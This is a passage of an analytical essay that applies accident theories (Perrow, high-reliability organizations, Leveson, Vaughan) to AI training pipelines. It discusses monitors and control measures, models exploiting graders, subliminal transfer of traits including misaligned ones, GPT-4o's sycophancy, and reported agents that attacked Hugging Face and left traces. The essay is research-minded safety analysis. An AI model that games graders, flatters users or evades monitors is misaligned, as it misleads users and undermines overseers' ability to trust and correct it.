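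Sensitivity to operations means a few people always have a detailed, current picture of what the system is doing. Navy officers call this "having the bubble". These people keep asking whether the known inputs explain the system's behaviour or whether something else is affecting it.

Commitment to resilience starts with assuming that some errors will get through. Teams practise responding to surprises, including by forming new groups at short notice. On an aircraft carrier, most officers know several jobs besides their own and could take one over in an emergency.

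Deference to expertise is the shift of authority that the researchers saw on the flight deck. Dietterich uses an earlier name for it, "under-specification of structures", which also covers how staff report anomalies. They describe an anomaly throughout the organisation instead of sending the report up a fixed line, hoping it reaches someone who understands it. A warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse might have reached the crew at Three Mile Island that way.

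Organisations do not necessarily follow these principles, even in the industries where researchers found them. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, considers air traffic control an exemplary case for comparing the principles with practice. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of the same industry, reports a gap between principles and practice.

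### The argument of the 1990s

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the US military handled its nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the Berkeley group, because no American nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in the records.

One of them happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the aircraft, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

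Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. *Accidents, Normal* credits him with adding that people can work out only so much under uncertainty and that groups within an organisation protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, the military often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to production pressure and "macho" values. Perrow wrote that summary himself, so it is not neutral. Sagan also argued that added safeguards can cause accidents.

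Both sides can cite close calls as evidence, so they are hard to interpret. At Volk Field, a wiring fault and a false alarm combined in a way nobody had planned for, as Perrow would expect. But an officer there saw the danger and stopped the aircraft, much as a deckhand on a carrier would. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how often such last-minute rescues succeed, which we cannot learn from one incident.

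La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994), complaining that Sagan had caricatured the Berkeley group's work by turning descriptions of a few organisations into a theory that good management can prevent accidents altogether. The early work largely supports him. Rochlin and colleagues opened their 1987 article by accepting that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. They also estimated a low but nonzero rate of serious failure, about one in a million settings of the landing machinery.

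Perrow answered that the group had chosen organisations with unusual advantages. Aircraft take off and land all day, so crews get constant practice at the riskiest moments, whereas a nuclear plant rarely starts up or shuts down. People in aviation also share information about errors, and powerful people have a personal interest in safety because they often fly. By this argument, a shipping company without these advantages could copy a carrier's habits and still not match its safety record.

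Perrow still held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a response to one of his later commentaries.

La Porte had not promised perfect safety, and Perrow agreed that better management could prevent ordinary component failures. They still disagreed about how much of the carriers' record came from their habits and how much from their circumstances. The Berkeley studies cannot settle this. Roberts acknowledges that most HRO research selects organisations because they are, or should be, reliable, and that the original project studied only parts of larger organisations. Perrow's case studies, by contrast, are mostly of accidents, and neither approach compares organisations that have the same technology but different habits.

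### The conditions behind the record

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the Berkeley group's examples were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors, limits how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. On this view, the systems were safe for the reasons Perrow gave, and their record gives little guidance for running a system with less slack.

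Dulac and colleagues also objected to an early definition by Roberts, which counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Almost any hazardous activity could fail at any second, so an organisation with daily accidents might pass this test. They preferred to compare accident rates and noted that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

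Their argument works better for air traffic control than for the carriers. Rochlin and colleagues found that nobody on or off the ship knew the content and order of every task in flight operations. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on a model deck and jammed it so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard to clear it. Even if the machinery is well understood, the movements of aircraft and people interact in ways that are hard to foresee.

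Perrow himself pointed out that air traffic control had less slack before it had separation rules. An organisation can therefore create some of the conditions that later keep it safe.

The two sides' writings point to five conditions that helped these organisations:

- Long operating experience. The Navy had flown aircraft from carriers since the 1920s, and Roberts says that all three organisations took many years to reach the performance that her group observed.
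- Stable technology. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carriers did adopt jets and angled decks, but Dulac and colleagues note that such changes came slowly.
- Agreement that safety comes before output. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences.
- Backup from existing staff. Carriers have little room for extra crew, but they keep some people "just watching" others' work and train officers to take over several jobs.
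- Outside watchers. A list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993 says that people will notice and criticise any decline in an HRO's service or safety almost immediately. Diablo Canyon's owner, for example, has to answer to a state regulator and deal with local politics.

No study has shown how much each condition contributes, because the three organisations had most of them at once. Some evidence suggests that safety suffers when other goals take priority. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, during combat in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Dulac and colleagues cite this and the grounding of the Enterprise as evidence of how combat affects reliability. But the Enterprise ran onto a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought the cause might have been partly an exercise that combined two normally separate ones. The grounding is therefore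 better evidence about the effects of a crowded training schedule than about those of combat.

### Carrying the principles to AI

Dietterich argues that people who use AI for dangerous work must function with it as a high-reliability organization. The AI should monitor its own behaviour, the human team and its surroundings for anomalies. Developers should combine several different models so that one model's error matters less. People should be able to understand and predict the system's behaviour. The AI should also detect when a problem is beyond its expertise and pass it to the right person.

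He adds that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales found 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. An officer at a desk could check each alarm before anyone acted on it, but an officer facing someone believed to be armed, with equally accurate software in a body camera, would not have enough slack to correct its mistakes.

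Dietterich's most ambitious proposal is for AI to monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them. This is easier to defend for an AI tool in a hospital than for a training pipeline, where part of the people's job is to check the AI. A model that could halt their work would need a more independent check on its own judgement.

In *The AI Two-Step*, Ansell, who directs Berkeley's Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, suggests looking first at how a technology can fail and then at how it interacts with the organisation around it. He asks whether AI will extend people's abilities or replace them, and borrows a distinction between two kinds of bureaucracy. In an "enabling" bureaucracy, employees can see how the technology works and repair it themselves. In a "coercive" one, its workings are hard to reach and specialists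 do the repairs. The essay is brief and offers no test of its own, but the question bears directly on a laboratory whose agents both write the code and fix it.

Reinforcement learning, unlike carrier operations, consists of trial and error. Rochlin's criteria include a reluctance to learn the main task this way, because the first error might leave no chance to try again. A team that wanted high reliability would have to keep the model's errors inside the container where it practises, and take far fewer chances with the graders, monitors and shared software that run the training.

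In a pipeline where agents launch the training runs, write the tasks and score the attempts, preoccupation with failure would require the team to investigate a surprising success as seriously as a crash, since a sudden rise in scores may mean that the model has found a flaw in the grader. The team would record near misses, such as a dangerous action that a monitor blocked, and thank an engineer who reported her own faulty test. If the monitor found nothing for a week, someone would plant a known fault to check whether the monitor still worked.

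Reluctance to simplify would mean questioning an agent's first explanation for a problem. A reviewer who had not worked on the run would look for other explanations, such as test answers that had leaked into the training data or an update that had changed the scoring. A second model might help if it was not a copy of the first.

Sensitivity to operations would require someone on duty at all hours who knew which runs were active, what had changed since the previous day and which agents could alter shared software. No one could read every attempt, so this person would read a sample in full and compare it with the agents' summaries. Commitment to resilience would require drills in which staff restored an earlier checkpoint, replaced a broken grader and traced a fault without help from agents. Otherwise engineers would gradually lose the skills they would need if the agents failed.

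Under deference to expertise, any engineer could pause a run without a manager's approval and without being penalized for a false alarm. The principle is harder to apply when an agent understands the fault best, as Claude did when it traced Anthropic's crashing training jobs to a debugging flag. A captain can defer to a young sailor because the Navy has trained him, his shipmates have watched him work, and he could die if the deck catches fire. A laboratory has weaker grounds for trusting an agent, especially if the fault may lie in the agent's own training. The laboratory could let agents stop a run and propose repairs but require a person to approve each repair, though that person would often understand the fault less well than the agent.

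## The view that the failures are ordinary and preventable

A third group of writers thinks that most serious accidents have ordinary causes, such as a warning that nobody passed on or a rule that nobody enforced, and that a reasonably well-managed company could have prevented them. Few AI companies could run a training pipeline the way the Navy runs a flight deck, and on this view they may not have to.

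### The warning before Three Mile Island

Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and that its terms are too vague to identify them. He also thought the theory was wrong in some crucial respects and of little use to policymakers. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he blamed the accident on management's failure to pass on information, and added that this explanation takes the blame off the control-room operators as effectively as Perrow's does.

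Devanney's *A Little Background* describes one such failure. After the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, Joe Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, circulated a memo suggesting that the company tell its other customers. A member of the department responsible for operator training replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out fine. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978, thirteen months before the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water.

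Nobody at the manufacturer had predicted the whole accident, with its shut valves and covered light, but an accident that depends on several failures can usually be stopped by removing one of them. A crew that had read Kelly's memo would have had good reason to leave the water running. Perrow could answer that some other combination of failures would have caused an accident with a different crew later. That may be true, but the memos are still evidence that this accident could have been prevented.

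### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to replace both older theories. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow and the Berkeley group both confused safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours.

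The Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned NASA spacecraft, was lost even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. As it descended, its legs unfolded and the movement produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The engineers who wrote the software had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines and the lander crashed.

Leveson and her co-authors therefore treat safety as a problem of control. Designers decide which states the system must never enter and write a constraint to rule out each one. They then assign a controller, either a person or a program, to enforce each constraint. Every controller acts on a process model, a representation of what the system is doing, and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents often happen when the model doesn't match the real system, as when the software's model showed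 the lander on the ground while it was still in the air.

The same method would work on a small part of an AI pipeline. Suppose a laboratory lets a new checkpoint work on the company's code only after a test for dangerous behaviour:

- **Constraint:** no checkpoint may work on company code until that same checkpoint has passed the test.
- **Controller:** a release program.
- **Action:** the program releases the checkpoint or holds it back.
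- **Feedback:** the test result, which the testing program writes to a shared file.

One night the testing program tests a checkpoint and writes "passed" in the file. Training continues and saves a newer checkpoint. The release program reads "passed" and releases the newer checkpoint untested. Each program does what its specification requires, but the feedback does not show which checkpoint passed. The relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the crew in a similar way.

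To enforce the constraint, an engineer could make the testing program record the checkpoint's identity with each result, and make the release program hold back any checkpoint that has no matching result. This would also catch a test that crashed halfway or an agent that copied an old file, even if the engineer had thought of neither. It partly answers the argument that nobody can check 166 million combinations of three parts, because engineers can instead list a much smaller number of dangerous states and prevent each one.

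The method works well here because a program can easily compare two identities. A rule that a model must not learn to exploit its grader would be much harder to enforce, because the main feedback on what the model has learned is the grader's score. Operators who have no instrument that shows the dangerous state are in the same position as the crew at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for the water level over the core.

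Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow gives each industry a single place on his chart, because engineers choose how tightly to couple a design and two nuclear plants can have different amounts of slack. They add that the chart predicts accident rates poorly, since airliners rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow placed among the simpler systems, has always been dangerous. This second objection is weaker, because Perrow expected mines to have plenty of component failures. But he conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some industries' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If he did, using the chart to explain those accidents is partly circular.

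If designers can choose how much slack to build in, it matters how much efficiency they lose by doing so. In a simulation of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, Leveson's group found that trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. The results may apply less to AI development, since an AI company can often repair software more cheaply than NASA can rebuild hardware. Still, they are evidence against Perrow's assumption that making a system safer must make it less efficient.

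### Hazards that people already knew about

*Unsafe at any AUC* applies Leveson's approach to AI. It argues that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons, so the disasters were not freak accidents. It also criticises AI developers for concentrating on the model itself, through benchmark scores and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, when safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and software around it.

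One of its examples is a program that American health-care providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The program used each patient's past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias and still missed the problem. The example is good evidence that a narrow view of a system is dangerous, but it doesn't fit the claim that people knew about the hazard and ignored it. Preventing this kind of failure requires better ways of finding faults, rather than stronger reasons to fix known ones.

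*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a clearer case of a known fault. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* argues that this was not a normal accident, since the cause was well understood. It also argues that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure, because the contractor's engineers and the soldiers had too little contact.

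The article traces this gap to the "waterfall" method, in which contractors fix the requirements first and operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, worked as an engineer on the Vincennes's combat system in the 1970s. He argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost. In 1988 the crew had to work this out by comparing readings, and they reported that the Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

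Perrow's theory still explains some of the evidence. The Vincennes's computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number to another plane just before the crew asked about it. When a Patriot shot down an American fighter in Iraq in 2003, nearby radars following the same aircraft had together produced a false missile track. But when a Patriot shot down a British jet that year, the problem was the system's poor recognition of friendly aircraft, which had already shown up in training exercises.

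AI companies do not generally build models by the waterfall method. They release new versions often, and their own staff use the agents they build, so complaints reach the developers quickly. The Dhahran patch is the more useful comparison, because a laboratory that tests its monitor on one-hour tasks and then leaves agents running for days is relying on the same kind of assumption about how people will use the system.

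### Normalization of deviance

Competent people sometimes leave a known hazard unfixed for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets, but each shuttle came home safely, and they gradually came to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it can happen even when everyone involved sincerely believes the risk is acceptable. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

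*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* names four mechanisms behind this drift and looks for each in AI companies. One is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. The paper draws on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight software responding to a faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down.

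| Mechanism | In a past disaster | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | With NASA's launches behind schedule, engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Staff who want to delay a release have to make the case against those who want speed |
| False assurance from prior success | Each safe flight with damaged seals made the next approval easier | Companies take good test scores and past releases without incident as evidence of safety |
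| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small anomalies informally, so the people who could have acted never heard of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the US aviation regulator | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

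The argument rests mainly on analogy. The paper's three disasters were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the paper acknowledges that they show how the mechanisms of drift work, "not how often they end in failure". Many organisations probably drift for years without an accident, and nobody investigates them. The paper also claims that mechanisms found separately in the past now appear together in AI, but its own account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance. Its evidence from AI companies consists of what outsiders can see, such as public resignations by safety researchers and the companies' own policies, and it does not measure drift inside any laboratory.

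The remedies also show that preventable failures are not necessarily easy to prevent. Since people can follow every procedure and still drift, the paper argues that more rules alone probably would not help. It recommends safety staff whose decision to delay a release can't be overruled by managers in a hurry to ship, written answers to every formal objection, and outside investigators who publish their findings in full, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes.

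### The argument after the summer of 2026

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan applied the third view to the attack on Hugging Face in September 2026, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. (They use "normal" to mean ordinary, not in Perrow's sense.) They distinguish alignment, which changes a model so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which puts safeguards around the model. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack, and so would existing norms for how organisations govern themselves.

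Security engineers mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, but they don't think control is a solved problem. They expect today's methods to fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in research, turn known techniques into usable tools, and change their organisations so that staff use them. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

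They also admit that their earlier work paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and too readily assumed that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission is important to the third view. If companies under commercial pressure regularly leave out a precaution that would have worked, outsiders will see serious accidents about as often as if the accidents had been unavoidable. But a law or a regulator could change the companies' behaviour.

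Kapoor and Narayanan find it somewhat reassuring that agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The reassurance is limited, because people cannot tell from the incidents they found how many they missed.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) are more critical of OpenAI. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the company's managers set the goals and safeguards, and its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. They describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards and warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour could help the company build its defence.

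Nguyen and colleagues mainly discuss legal responsibility, which is a different question from whether the accident was foreseeable. A company can be responsible for harm that nobody could have predicted in detail, just as the owner of an escaped tiger is usually responsible for the harm it does. Their stronger evidence is the series of warnings, because it concerns what staff knew and decided at the time.

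### Perrow's answer, and the problem of hindsight

Perrow had already conceded much of this when he declined to count disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal as system accidents. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) likewise called that year's Fukushima nuclear disaster "prosaic". A longer list of preventable disasters therefore does not refute his claim that some accidents would remain after people had prevented all the others. Downer (2010) writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that few of Perrow's critics, when pressed, deny that normal accidents exist. The critics mostly disagree about how common such accidents are and how useful the idea is.

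Perrow also doubted that preventable accidents would be prevented. In *Accidents, Normal* he describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving its premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It hired more traders and cut back on the inspectors who visited its clients' properties. More of those properties burned or exploded, but the trading profits more than covered the claims, and the public bore the rest of the losses.

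Defenders of normal accident theory mainly reply that the failures look preventable only in hindsight. After an accident, investigators know which of the thousands of small irregularities in a plant mattered. Downer argues that nothing distinguished those irregularities from the rest beforehand, so their significance is "an artifact of hindsight". Dekker similarly describes human error as a judgement that people make afterwards about actions that made sense to the workers at the time.

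Perrow's favourite illustration was a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Federal inspectors approved it shortly after the company's gas leak at Bhopal. Nine months later, a similar leak there put about 135 people in hospital, and the inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". The example shows how an outcome can change an inspector's opinion of the same plant. But Perrow blamed the first approval on the regulator's incompetence, which would mean that competent inspectors could have seen the danger before the leak.

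The best way to limit hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before the accident. Kelly's memo and the Thiokol engineers' objections meet this standard, as does a US government audit that criticised the testing of the Vincennes's combat system. The auditors published it three weeks after the ship shot down the airliner, but they had finished their interviews months earlier.

Even a written warning does not show that people should have acted on it, unless we know how many similar warnings came to nothing. After almost any accident at Anthropic, someone could probably find a transcript that looked like a warning among the roughly 100,000 flagged that week. To show that the staff had been careless, an investigator would have to explain why that transcript should have stood out from the others.

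Downer also challenges the assumption, which he thinks Perrow shared, that every accident outside Perrow's category is foreseeable. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would stop before it became dangerous. Decades of experience and many laboratory tests suggested that inspectors would find any crack long before it grew too long for the straps to stop. But tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, which the straps could not contain.

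This was a component failure, with no baffling combination of faults. Official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, as Hopkins might have done. Downer thinks the deeper cause was a reasonable, well-tested belief about metal that turned out to be false. He calls such events epistemic accidents and expects more of them in highly innovative technologies, where engineers have less experience with which to correct their theories. Unlike a normal accident, an epistemic accident is likely to happen again for the same reason, so engineers can learn a great deal from the first one. Developers of AI models have only a few years' experience of training them with automated graders, and some of their well-tested beliefs about what the models learn could be wrong in the same way.

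## Do the parts of the pipeline interact in ways nobody expects?

Perrow listed the signs of interactive complexity in *Accidents, Normal*. The parts of a complex system sit close together, share components and feed back into one another, and several controls act on them at once. Operators must infer what is happening from indirect information, and nobody fully understands the process. A linear system has separate parts, single-purpose connections, and instruments that directly show people what they need to know.

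In extracts from his book collected by a reader (*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, 2022), Perrow says that planned, visible interactions far outnumber the others in every system, even the most complex. A few surprises are therefore not enough to make a pipeline complex. He also counted the production of fighter planes and drugs as linear, although it is far from simple, so the technical difficulty of building a large model is not evidence that the pipeline is either linear or complex.

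### Closeness of parts

In one of Perrow's examples, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but they were close enough for oil to leak from one to the other.

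Two programs are close in this sense when they can both change the same file or machine. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 failures over eight weeks in an AI personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. All were silent, meaning that the automated checks showed nothing wrong. In one, the assistant wrote notes about a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for control instructions. Any text in that file made the assistant answer messages with a short acknowledgement, which another program deleted before it reached the user. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every program was working as designed.

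Wu's study covers only one system, which had one human operator and did not train models. Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. The study is good evidence that such failures happen, but its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Agents in an AI laboratory are close in the same way when they share code, storage and computing clusters. Containers separate them, at least while a model is training on tasks. Developers can therefore control how strongly their pipeline shows this sign by deciding which agents can write to which shared resources.

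### Shared components

A shared component can produce a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts or safeguards at once. Wu's assistant had 827 automated checks, all run by one program. The program read each check's code from one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months the program ran nothing for those 67 and recorded a pass each time.

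Different parts of an AI pipeline can rely on the same model. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews proposed changes, and generates and processes training data. If one version of Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, it could write that bug and then miss it in review. The companies' own accounts establish that they use models this way, but are much weaker evidence of how often the errors coincide, which would determine how dangerous the practice is.

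### Feedback loops

Reinforcement learning is a feedback loop by design, because the model's attempts affect its training, which affects its next attempts. A longer loop forms when one model writes training data for another. Developers intend both loops, but they may not know everything that passes through the loops.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

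1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those lists. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.
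5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student whose teacher had received no such instruction.

Students usually picked up the preference, more strongly for politicians than for animals. One control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in 78 per cent. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's number lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect with misaligned behaviour, and with code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

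In the original experiments, the trait passed only when the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. Training a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs adjusts the student's weights. If both models started from the same weights, then under certain conditions that adjustment also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects.

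*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared base is not strictly necessary but makes a large difference when the data consists of numbers. With the same small base model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, same-base pairs had no consistent advantage. Most of the detailed tests used models with 160 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of commercial models.

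A developer would therefore weaken this route by starting each model from new random weights, but it would stay open if the developer fine-tuned several versions of the same base model on each other's output.

Repeated copying might make a trait stronger or weaker. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through three chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of one base trained on its predecessor's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth generation, so the loop weakened the trait but did not remove it. (The researchers had chosen two of the three teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so other chains might fade faster.)

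The same experiment showed that testing a model's outputs can miss its teachers' influence. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that the models had trained with, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the teachers' influence. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can instead acquire a related trait, such as a liking for a different colour, which a test for the original trait would miss.

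These results establish that a pipeline can have a connection that nobody designed and that filters don't remove, but not that such a connection has caused harm in a commercial model. The traits were mostly harmless preferences, and one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost no effect. For a few animals, training on numbers from a model that preferred the animal made the trained model choose it less often.

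### Interacting controls

The reward signals in reinforcement learning are controls, because each one pushes the model's behaviour in some direction. A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 may have come from how several of them combined. The company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

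According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff prepared such updates by testing many small changes separately, combining them in one model and then evaluating the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

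Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points lower than a frank one, and two new changes each add 2 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 1 point lower, so training discourages flattery. With both, it scores 1 point higher, so training encourages flattery. An engineer who tested the changes separately would have approved them both.

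The evidence for this account is incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". To confirm it, the company could have trained eight versions, one for each combination of the three changes, but the post reports no such comparison. The thumbs-up reward might explain most of the problem by itself, since OpenAI acknowledged that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In that case, the problem would be closer to a component failure.

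OpenAI had also tested the combined model before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no launch test measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The release finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

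Perrow's theory helps explain how a bad combination could have passed separate tests. The rest of the incident fits the view that such failures are preventable, because testing for sycophancy or giving more weight to the testers' doubts might have stopped the release. OpenAI later added both to its process.

### Indirect information

The crew at Three Mile Island had to judge the water level over the core from a gauge on another tank. AI developers similarly judge a model from test scores, samples of its output and users' complaints. Anthropic relied on these signs in the summer of 2025, when three separate faults affecting the servers that ran Claude for customers lowered the quality of its answers. The company described the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

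| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected from 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips put stray characters into answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Reversed on 2 September |
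| New code for choosing the next word triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed between 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when engineers made a routine, unrelated change to how they spread work across servers and it sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

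The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two calculations that used different numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

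The overlap made the causes hard to find because each fault produced different symptoms on different systems at different rates. Users' reports contradicted one another and looked like random variation. The standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, the company did not discover until 12 September that Opus 3 was also affected.

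Two interactions match Perrow's description well. The change on 29 August made an existing fault worse, and a correct repair uncovered a hidden bug. But the three faults did not combine to cause one larger failure, and each would have lowered quality by itself. Their overlap mainly slowed diagnosis. The same faults would matter more if a developer used the affected software to generate a model's practice attempts in training, because the model would learn from the corrupted answers.

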